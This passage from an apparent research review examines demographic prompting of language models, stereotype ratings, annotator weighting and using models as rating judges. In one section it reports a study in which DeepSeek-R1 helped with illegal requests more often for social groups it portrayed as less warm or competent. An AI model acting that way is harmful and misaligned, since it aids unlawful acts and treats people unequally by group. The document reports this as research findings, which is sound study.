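For the instruction-tuned models, the average effect of naming a group was close to zero, but its direction depended on the group. Naming white people or men improved the match slightly, while naming Black people lowered the match with Black annotators by 0.033. The largest drops were on offensiveness, where the score fell by 0.087 for Black women, by 0.074 for Black annotators, and by 0.035 for both women and Asian annotators. On politeness, no minority profile made the match worse.

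The next table shows why the profiles had uneven effects on offensiveness. The second column gives the difference between each group's average rating and the average of all annotators, on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that represented the group accurately would shift its ratings by about the same amount.

| Group named | Real difference | Shift in base models | Shift in instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
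| White people | -0.018 | -0.070 | -0.026 |
| Black people | +0.052 | +0.005 | +0.080 |
| Asian people | -0.003 | -0.031 | +0.010 |
| Men | +0.006 | -0.044 | -0.004 |
| Women | +0.003 | -0.026 | +0.039 |

Black annotators found the comments more offensive than average, but the Black profile raised the instruction-tuned models' ratings by about 50% more than that difference. The profile for women raised ratings by 0.039, although women's ratings were almost the same as everyone else's. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the profiles trigger a stereotype that these groups take offence easily.

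That conclusion fits the figures, but exaggeration alone doesn't explain why the match got worse. If the models had started at the average human rating, they would have been 0.052 below Black annotators, and a shift of 0.080 would have put them 0.028 above, which is closer. More likely, the models' ratings were already high enough before the shift. Across models and profiles, the more a profile raised the offensiveness ratings, the worse the match became, with a correlation of -0.93.

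The politeness results show the same pattern. Without a profile, the models' average rating of the emails was 0.38, compared with 0.58 from people, so almost any increase brought the models closer to people. The Asian profile raised the instruction-tuned models' ratings by 0.029, even though Asian annotators rated the emails 0.027 below average. Only five of the 11 profiles for race, gender or both moved ratings in the direction of the group's real difference from the average. A profile can therefore bring a model closer to a group's ratings by correcting a general error, without adding any knowledge of the group. To find out whether demographic prompting works, researchers need to check whether the model reproduces both each group's ratings and the differences between groups.

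Instruction tuning seems to cause the uneven effects, since profiles helped base models with every racial and gender group. But switching to a base model is not a good solution, because instruction-tuned models scored 0.077 higher than base models on average without profiles, and profiles raised the base models' scores by only 0.014. Larger models matched annotators better overall but gained no more from profiles than smaller ones. The largest model had 70 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the most capable commercial assistants.

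### Changing the wording

Some of these failures might come from the wording of the profile. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) compared nine ways to describe a person to five instruction-tuned models. The prompts addressed the model directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), described someone in the third person, or used an interview in which the person states their race and gender. Some suggested race and gender through a title and surname, such as "Ms. Hernandez".

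Interviews and names worked best, producing less stereotyped self-descriptions and answers to political and social surveys that were closer to the real group's. Names may help because they are less closely tied to generalisations about a group than labels such as "Hispanic woman" are. But they make the prompt less precise, since a surname only suggests someone's race.

Occhipinti and colleagues also tried an interview format, and the results got worse. The average effect of a profile on instruction-tuned models fell by 0.020 and became negative for all 16 groups they tested. This doesn't directly contradict the result from Lutz and colleagues, who compared ways of naming a group on opinion surveys. Occhipinti and colleagues compared naming a group with not naming one, on ratings of texts. An interview may be the best way to name a group on one task even if naming no group is better on another.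 Researchers who want a model to give trait ratings as a Black annotator would have to test the wording on trait ratings.

### Asking a model to estimate a group's opinion

Demographic prompting can also mean asking a model to estimate how common an opinion is in a group. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for this use in *From Fallback to Frontline*. They asked models and people what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find each of 120 online comments toxic. They then compared these estimates with the actual percentages among the people who rated each comment, about 55 women, 54 men and 15 non-binary people.

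A single estimate from a GPT model was more accurate than a single person's for all three groups, even when that person belonged to the group. People tended to underestimate how many would find a comment toxic. Women's estimates for men were especially inaccurate.

Amin and colleagues explain the result by dividing the error into parts. If *k* people or model runs each give an estimate and a researcher averages them, the expected squared error is

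$$\text{MSE}_k=\mu^2+\gamma V+\frac{(1-\gamma)V}{k}$$

Here *μ* is the average error in one direction, *V* is how much individual estimates vary and *γ* is how strongly their errors are correlated. Averaging reduces only the last part of the formula. People's estimates vary a lot, so a single one is unreliable, while a model gives nearly the same answer each time. If the model's average error is small, its first answer is already good, and asking again adds little.

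For women, one model estimate was also about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own reactions to the comment. This is less impressive than it sounds, because it reflects the imprecision of such small samples as well as the model's accuracy. Suppose 70% of women find a comment toxic. If one woman's yes or no is treated as an estimate of 100% or 0%, its expected squared error is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Averaging five women's answers reduces this to 0.042. A model that always answered "50%" would do slightly better on this comment, with an error of 0.2² = 0.04.

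These findings are compatible with the failures of demographic prompting because Amin and colleagues compared models with people, whereas Occhipinti and colleagues compared prompts that named a group with prompts that didn't. A model can estimate women's reactions well by identifying comments that almost everyone finds toxic, without capturing how women's reactions differ from men's. When Amin and colleagues tested whether estimates captured the differences between men's and non-binary people's reactions to each comment, people significantly outperformed most models.

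On a separate dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, the models' errors were also generally larger for Black annotators than for white annotators. Errors also rose as the group narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated Black or Latino women. Noise may explain some of this increase, because narrower groups contain fewer annotators and their real percentages are less certain. Narrowing a group didn't always increase the error. For many models, it was no larger for Gen Z men without a college education than for Gen Z as a whole.

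Further training had mixed effects here too. Amin and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of the same models on estimating women's reactions. For Gemma 3 12B, instruction tuning made the estimates more consistent, cutting their variance from about 0.033 to 0.001, but raised their average error in one direction from about 1 percentage point to 10. Letting models reason before answering didn't reliably help, because they tended to apply the definition of toxicity themselves instead of estimating how many people would call the comment toxic.

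### Past ratings and demographics

Another approach is to train a model on annotators' ratings instead of relying on what it already associates with a group. Orlikowski and colleagues did this with Llama 3 8B and the full DEMO dataset, which has 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people. They trained four versions of the model to predict how a particular person would rate a text:

1. The first received only the text.
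2. The second also received the annotator's age, gender, race and education.
3. The third received an ID number for the annotator instead.
4. The fourth received both the ID number and the demographic details.

An ID number is arbitrary, but it lets the model connect a person with their earlier ratings. When the test used new texts rated by the same people, demographic details improved the predictions somewhat and ID numbers improved them much more. Adding demographic details to the ID number made no substantial difference.

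The researchers then tested the models on people whose ratings were not in the training data. For these people, demographic details gave almost no advantage over the text alone. If the second model had learned how, say, older Black women tend to rate comments, that knowledge should have carried over to new people.

To find out what the second model had learned, Orlikowski and colleagues separated annotators with a unique combination of demographic details from those with a common one. The politeness data, for example, include 24 white women in their sixties with a college degree but only one Asian woman of the same age and education. The details helped most for annotators with unique combinations and gave no consistent benefit for the others. A unique combination identifies a single person, so the model had mostly learned to recognise individuals.

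Annotator groups can still differ in their average ratings. On a five-point scale, the real difference for Black annotators on offensiveness is about 0.2 points. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point and 13% of annotators are Black, this difference accounts for less than 1% of the variation between ratings. It can therefore noticeably bias an average but is almost useless for predicting one person's rating.

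For trait ratings, this suggests that an annotator's ratings of some groups may predict their ratings of another group better than their race or gender does. Cao and colleagues' survey could provide a small test, since each participant rated four groups. A model trained this way would still need real ratings from Black annotators, so it could extend a survey but not replace one.

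## Whether human or model ratings can serve as a neutral standard

Researchers usually treat human ratings as the right answer and score a model by how closely it matches them. Some now use a model's ratings as the measure instead. Both sets of ratings depend on whose views went into them, so neither is strictly neutral. How much this matters depends on what the ratings are used to judge.

### Four kinds of standard

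A trait rating could be a standard for what a society believes about a group, what an annotator group believes about it, what is true of the group, or how a model should behave. Suppose survey respondents, asked how society views a group, rate it 45 on the scale from repellent to likable, and a model answers the same question. The table shows what researchers could conclude.

| Standard | The model also gives 45 | The model gives 60 |
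|---|---|---|
| What society believes | The model and the participants describe the same stereotype, though both could be wrong about how common it is | The model, the participants or both misjudge society, or the prompt wording affected the answer |
| What an annotator group believes | Nothing, because participants didn't give their own views | Nothing, for the same reason |
| What is true of the target group | Nothing, because the model learned from people's writing | At most one rating is right, if the trait has a true value at all |
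| How a model should behave | The model can describe the stereotype but may or may not act on it | The model describes the group more kindly than people do but may still treat its members badly |

A society's belief about a group can mean either the average of its members' own opinions or the reputation they think the group has. Ratings differed considerably between the two in Kurdi's survey, so researchers have to choose one meaning before they treat any rating as the standard.

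When a model's ratings match people's ratings of some groups, researchers sometimes trust the model on groups that people haven't rated. Cao and colleagues did this with pairs of identities, such as Hispanic unemployed people. For each trait, they took RoBERTa's score for the pair and subtracted the higher of its scores for the two separate groups. A positive result means the model links the trait more strongly with the pair than with either group alone.

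The largest result was for Jamaican mechanics and "trustworthy". This is not a well-known stereotype, and Cao and colleagues noticed that almost every nationality combined with "mechanic" came out as trustworthy and likable. RoBERTa's scores for mechanics alone were low on these traits, and adding any nationality raised them to about average.

For combinations of race and gender, 83% of the associations RoBERTa produced matched those in an earlier study of people, compared with 72% for random guessing. RoBERTa found 65% of the associations people had reported, compared with 50% for guessing. Although both rates are better than chance, they are far too low for RoBERTa to stand in for a survey.

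Agreement among models cannot replace agreement with people. The 34 models that Mahmud and colleagues tested ranked profiles in much the same order, but their average ratings ranged from 3.87 to 5.09 on a seven-point scale, so scores would depend heavily on which model a researcher chose as the standard.

To learn what an annotator group believes, researchers need to ask enough of its members. Even if a model's ratings closely match the group's average, that doesn't show the model has learned anything specific to the group, because different groups often agree.

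Agreement between people and a model is not evidence that a stereotype is true, because the model's ratings are not independent of people's. Researchers could check beliefs about a group's wealth against income statistics, but no comparable record shows how likable a group is. An average rating is also not necessarily more accurate than the ratings that differ from it. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two meanings of bias that researchers often confuse, statistical deviation and prejudice. An annotator whose ratings are far from the average is biased in the statistical sense, but may know more about the group than the other annotators do, in which case the average may reflect prejudice.

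A report that society finds a group untrustworthy does not establish how a model should treat the group's members. A historian may want a model to describe a stereotype accurately, while a job applicant needs it to ignore the same stereotype. The purpose of a question can also change how people answer it. In an experiment that Fleisig and colleagues describe, annotators were less willing to say that an outfit broke a dress code than to say that it had the features the code prohibited.

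### How weighting changes the average

Even for a single standard, researchers have to decide how much each annotator counts. White annotators in the survey by Cao and colleagues gave Black people an average of 40.3 for how likable society finds them, and Black annotators gave 62.1. White people made up 55.4% of the sample and Black people 15.1%. Weighting the two averages by these shares gives

$$\frac{0.554\times 40.3+0.151\times 62.1}{0.554+0.151}=45.0$$

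Weighting the Black annotators' rating (62.1) and the other group's (40.3) equally gives an average of 51.2, on the "likable" side of the midpoint, whereas the sample's weights put it on the "repellent" side. The average passes 50 once Black annotators have about 44.5% of the weight. One other trait of the 16 also changes sides, with Black people rated slightly conventional (47.1) under the sample's weights and slightly alternative (51.1) under equal weights.

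The choice of weights alone can change a model's score. Precision at 3 counts each of a model's strongest associations as correct if it is on the same side of 50 as people's average rating. An association between Black people and "likable" would count as wrong with the sample's weights but correct with equal weights.

The survey's own average counted every annotator equally, and the mix of annotators varied between target groups, so it used neither set of weights. The decimals in the published averages suggest that 7 Black and 11 white annotators rated Black people, which would make their combined average about 49.

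With so few people, none of these averages is clearly above or below 50. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 21 points, both 45.0 and 51.2 have a margin of error of about 10 points. Only one Black participant seems to have rated men, so weighting racial groups equally would give that person's ratings as much weight as those of all 12 white annotators combined.

Weighting ratings by each group's share of the population is reasonable if the standard is a society's average opinion. It is harder to justify here, because the survey asked every annotator to estimate how American society sees Black people. If white and Black annotators give different estimates, the more accurate estimate deserves more weight, whichever group is larger. Researchers could compare both estimates with a large survey of Americans' own opinions to see which is more accurate, though this would test estimates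 of average opinion rather than of a group's reputation.

### Stereotypes in hate-speech labels

People's stereotypes can also affect labels that are not about traits. Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2023), in *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes*, asked 857 American adults to rate a typical member of each of eight groups, including women, Muslims and African Americans. The warmth score combined friendliness, helpfulness and peacefulness, and the competence score used only intelligence. Both scores ranged from 1 to 8. The participants then decided which of 56 posts from the social media site Gab were hate speech, with seven posts mentioning each group.

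For each extra point of competence that participants gave a group, they labelled 3% more posts about it as hate speech. Warmth made no significant difference. The effect of competence is small. Over the whole scale it comes to about 23%, so someone who would label three of the seven posts as hate speech after giving a group the lowest rating would label about 3.7 after giving it the highest. The researchers had also chosen posts that earlier annotators disagreed about, and stereotypes may matter less when a post is clearly hateful or harmless.

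Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues relate the result to Cuddy, Fiske and Glick's finding that people tend to neglect groups they see as incompetent. Annotators may pay less attention to attacks on those groups. But the result is a correlation, and something else, such as a participant's politics, could affect both the trait ratings and the labels.

Participants also disagreed less about groups they considered more competent, with the odds of disagreement falling by about 25% per point of perceived competence. However, the paper's formula for disagreement counts the people who gave the same label, which would make it a measure of agreement. This is probably an error in the write-up, but if the researchers used the formula as printed, the finding is the reverse of what they report.

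To find out whether such patterns also appear in software, the researchers analysed 27,665 Gab posts labelled by 18 trained annotators. An earlier version of the paper, *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021), describes this analysis most fully. The researchers had no trait ratings from these annotators and instead scored each group by how close its name was to lists of words for warmth and competence in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia.

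The trained annotators disagreed less about posts that mentioned groups with high warmth or competence scores. But unlike the untrained participants, they were less likely to label a post as hate speech if it mentioned a group with a high competence score. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest that training had taught them to look out for the usual targets of hate speech. If so, instructions and training can reverse a stereotype's effect on labels.

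The researchers then trained a BERT-based classifier on 80% of the posts and tested it on the rest, and repeated this 100 times with different splits. The classifier was more likely both to flag harmless posts and to miss hateful ones when the posts mentioned groups with lower warmth and competence scores. It wrongly flagged every harmless post that mentioned bisexual people, compared with 3% of those that mentioned Buddhists.

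They conclude that classifiers learn stereotypes from people's labels, but noisy labels are a simpler explanation that also fits the evidence. The annotators disagreed more about posts on these groups, so those labels were probably noisier, and a classifier trained on noisy labels will make more false positives and false negatives. BERT was also trained on general text before it was trained on the labels, so a stereotype in its predictions may not have come from the annotators.

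The classifier experiment counts a prediction as an error when it differs from the annotators' majority label, so it can't detect a stereotype that the classifier and the majority share. The researchers also used word embeddings to measure society's stereotypes. Such measures can match people's judgments poorly, as Nicolas and Caliskan found with a different embedding model.

### Choosing a model as the instrument

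Researchers who want a model to do the rating often choose the one whose ratings best match people's. They may leave out cases where people disagree before comparing the ratings.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts*, studied whether models help with illegal requests and whether this depends on who is asking. They wanted to know if DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning portrayed the user's social group as warm or competent. There were too many texts for people to rate, so they chose a model in three steps:

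1. Two trained annotators rated 300 texts for warmth and competence.
2. For each dimension, the researchers kept only the texts that both annotators had scored identically.
3. They tested three models on the remaining texts and chose the most accurate.

| Model | Accuracy for warmth | Accuracy for competence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.55% | 65.19% |
| o3-mini | 83.64% | 72.96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.55% | 97.04% |

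The annotators agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.79 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The table's percentages fit totals of 275 texts for warmth and 270 for competence, so the researchers probably dropped 25 texts from the warmth ratings and 30 from the competence ratings.

Gemini would still have come first on both dimensions even if it had got all the missing texts wrong and its rivals had got them all right. But its accuracy is less certain than it looks. Measured against one annotator's scores for all 300 texts, it would have been between 90% and 99% for warmth and between 87% and 97% for competence.

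Wang and colleagues then used Gemini's ratings to show that DeepSeek-R1 was more likely to help with illegal requests from groups that it portrayed in its reasoning as less warm or less competent. If the 300 texts were typical, human annotators would have disagreed about roughly one in ten of the texts Gemini rated. For those texts, the study used Gemini's interpretation as the measurement, though nobody had tested how Gemini rated texts on which people disagree.

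Dropping items on which annotators disagree is easier to defend here than it would be for trait ratings. There is a fairly definite answer to whether a text describes a group as honest, but annotators can reasonably disagree about how honest society considers the group. Two annotators are too few to show whether disagreement follows race or gender. A researcher who used this procedure to choose a model for rating social groups could remove the cases on which annotator groups differ, then report near-perfect agreement with people.

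The validation method can change which model researchers choose as a judge. They usually combine several people's ratings of each item into one "gold" label and choose the model that agrees with these labels most often, even if the people disagreed for good reasons and no single label is correct. In the experiments in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), existing methods sometimes selected a model that performed up to 34% worse than the one selected by alternative methods.

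### Whether disagreement is information

*What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) describes how researchers came to question the traditional assumption that each item has one correct label, which combining several people's answers will reveal. Aroyo and Welty argued that disagreement often comes from ambiguous items rather than careless annotators. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski studied judgements of whether one sentence follows from another, and found that disagreement persisted as they collected more ratings. If carelessness were the only cause, the ratings should have settled around one answer. Basile and colleagues concluded that researchers should account for disagreement when evaluating models.

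Perspectivism is the view that datasets and models should preserve people's different judgements instead of reducing them to one label. The case for this seems strong with trait ratings, because averaging them can produce a stereotype that hardly any annotator reported.

The main argument against treating all annotator disagreement as differences in perspective is that much of it is error. In the survey by Cao and colleagues, 46% of participants failed the quality checks, and including them all as valid perspectives would have added many careless answers to the data.

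*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) takes a middle position. It argues that researchers should reduce disagreement that comes from inattention, unclear instructions or mistakes, because it is noise, but should record and analyse disagreement as signal when the task requires people to draw on their own beliefs and experience.

This distinction is useful but hard to apply to perceived social views. Annotators' own beliefs affect their reports of what society thinks, so disagreement can't be treated simply as noise, as it could if the task were purely factual. It can also be impossible to tell whether a strange answer, such as the Black annotators' ratings of cis people, is a mistake or an unusual view.

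Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge that perspectivist methods will have limited use unless researchers can check quality without discarding real disagreement. One option is to include questions with obvious answers. In a trait survey, someone who reports that society sees wealthy people as poor is probably not reading the question. Such questions would catch careless participants without penalising anyone for an unusual opinion about a contested trait.

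### Proposed remedies and objections to them

Representative samples would correct some distortions. Workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, are younger and more often white than the US population. A few people can also label much of a dataset if there is no limit per person.

Even an average from a perfectly representative sample follows the majority. Fleisig and colleagues cite evidence that combined labels match those of white annotators disproportionately well. They add that simple averaging ignores differences in how much people know about a subject and how much a model's decisions affect them. These objections are weak if researchers only want to estimate average opinion in a society, but much stronger if the ratings will guide how a model treats a minority.

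Reporting results by annotator group would let readers see differences that are lost in an average and weight the groups themselves. Its main weakness is that it can make a group seem to have a single view, even though race and gender explain only a small share of the variation between individual ratings of texts. In the research that Fleisig and colleagues review, race helped predict disagreement about hate speech, but gender and education did not. People's social media use and their opinions on whether toxic content is a problem helped a great deal.

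Reporting the spread within each group would show more clearly that its members disagree. Fleisig and colleagues also argue that researchers should hear from people of different backgrounds even if those people often agree. But dividing the sample further requires more annotators, and detailed demographic data can threaten privacy. In the data Orlikowski and colleagues used, some annotators have a unique combination of demographic details, so anyone who knows they took part could identify their answers.

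Using the whole distribution of ratings as the target would preserve disagreement without requiring researchers to decide in advance which demographic divisions matter. The result would depend on how they compare distributions. *What Majority Labels Hide* mentions the Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between two distributions' shares for each answer. Suppose everyone rates a group 1 on a five-point scale, one model always answers 2 and another always answers 5. The Manhattan distance is 2 for both models, although the second model's ratings are much further from people's. The earth mover's distance, which Occhipinti and colleagues used, is 1 for the first model and 4 for the second.

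Distributions are also harder to estimate than averages. Twenty ratings on a slider from 0 to 100 can give a rough average but reveal little about how opinions are distributed. Distributions don't avoid the problem of weights either, because a pooled distribution still weights each annotator group by its share of the sample. Many applications also need a single answer. A moderation system has to remove a comment or leave it up, even if it correctly predicts that 60% of people would find it offensive. Fleisig and colleagues report that most perspectivist papers still evaluate models against averaged labels, and attribute this to the lack of any other way to judge a single output.

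Recruiting annotators from the target group would give more say to the people a stereotype affects. Occhipinti and colleagues caution that telling a model to answer as a member of the group does not replace recruiting them. Experience of prejudice can be a form of expertise, but researchers rarely recruit annotators for it.

However, Krueger's results suggest that members of a group are not necessarily better judges of what the rest of society thinks. People may also favour their own group, so asking only men about men, or only wealthy people about wealthy people, could produce flattering ratings. Repeated surveys can burden small minorities, who may get little in return if the resulting system works no better for them. Costs also rise, since a survey of 25 target groups would need 25 separate panels, some from hard-to-reach populations.

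A researcher who combines these panels with a general sample must still decide how much weight to give each. Population data can help if the aim is to measure opinion. But if the aim is to set rules for a model's behaviour, the weights determine whose objections can change the rules. Collecting more ratings can't settle whose objections should count, so whoever chooses the weights should publish them with the reasons.
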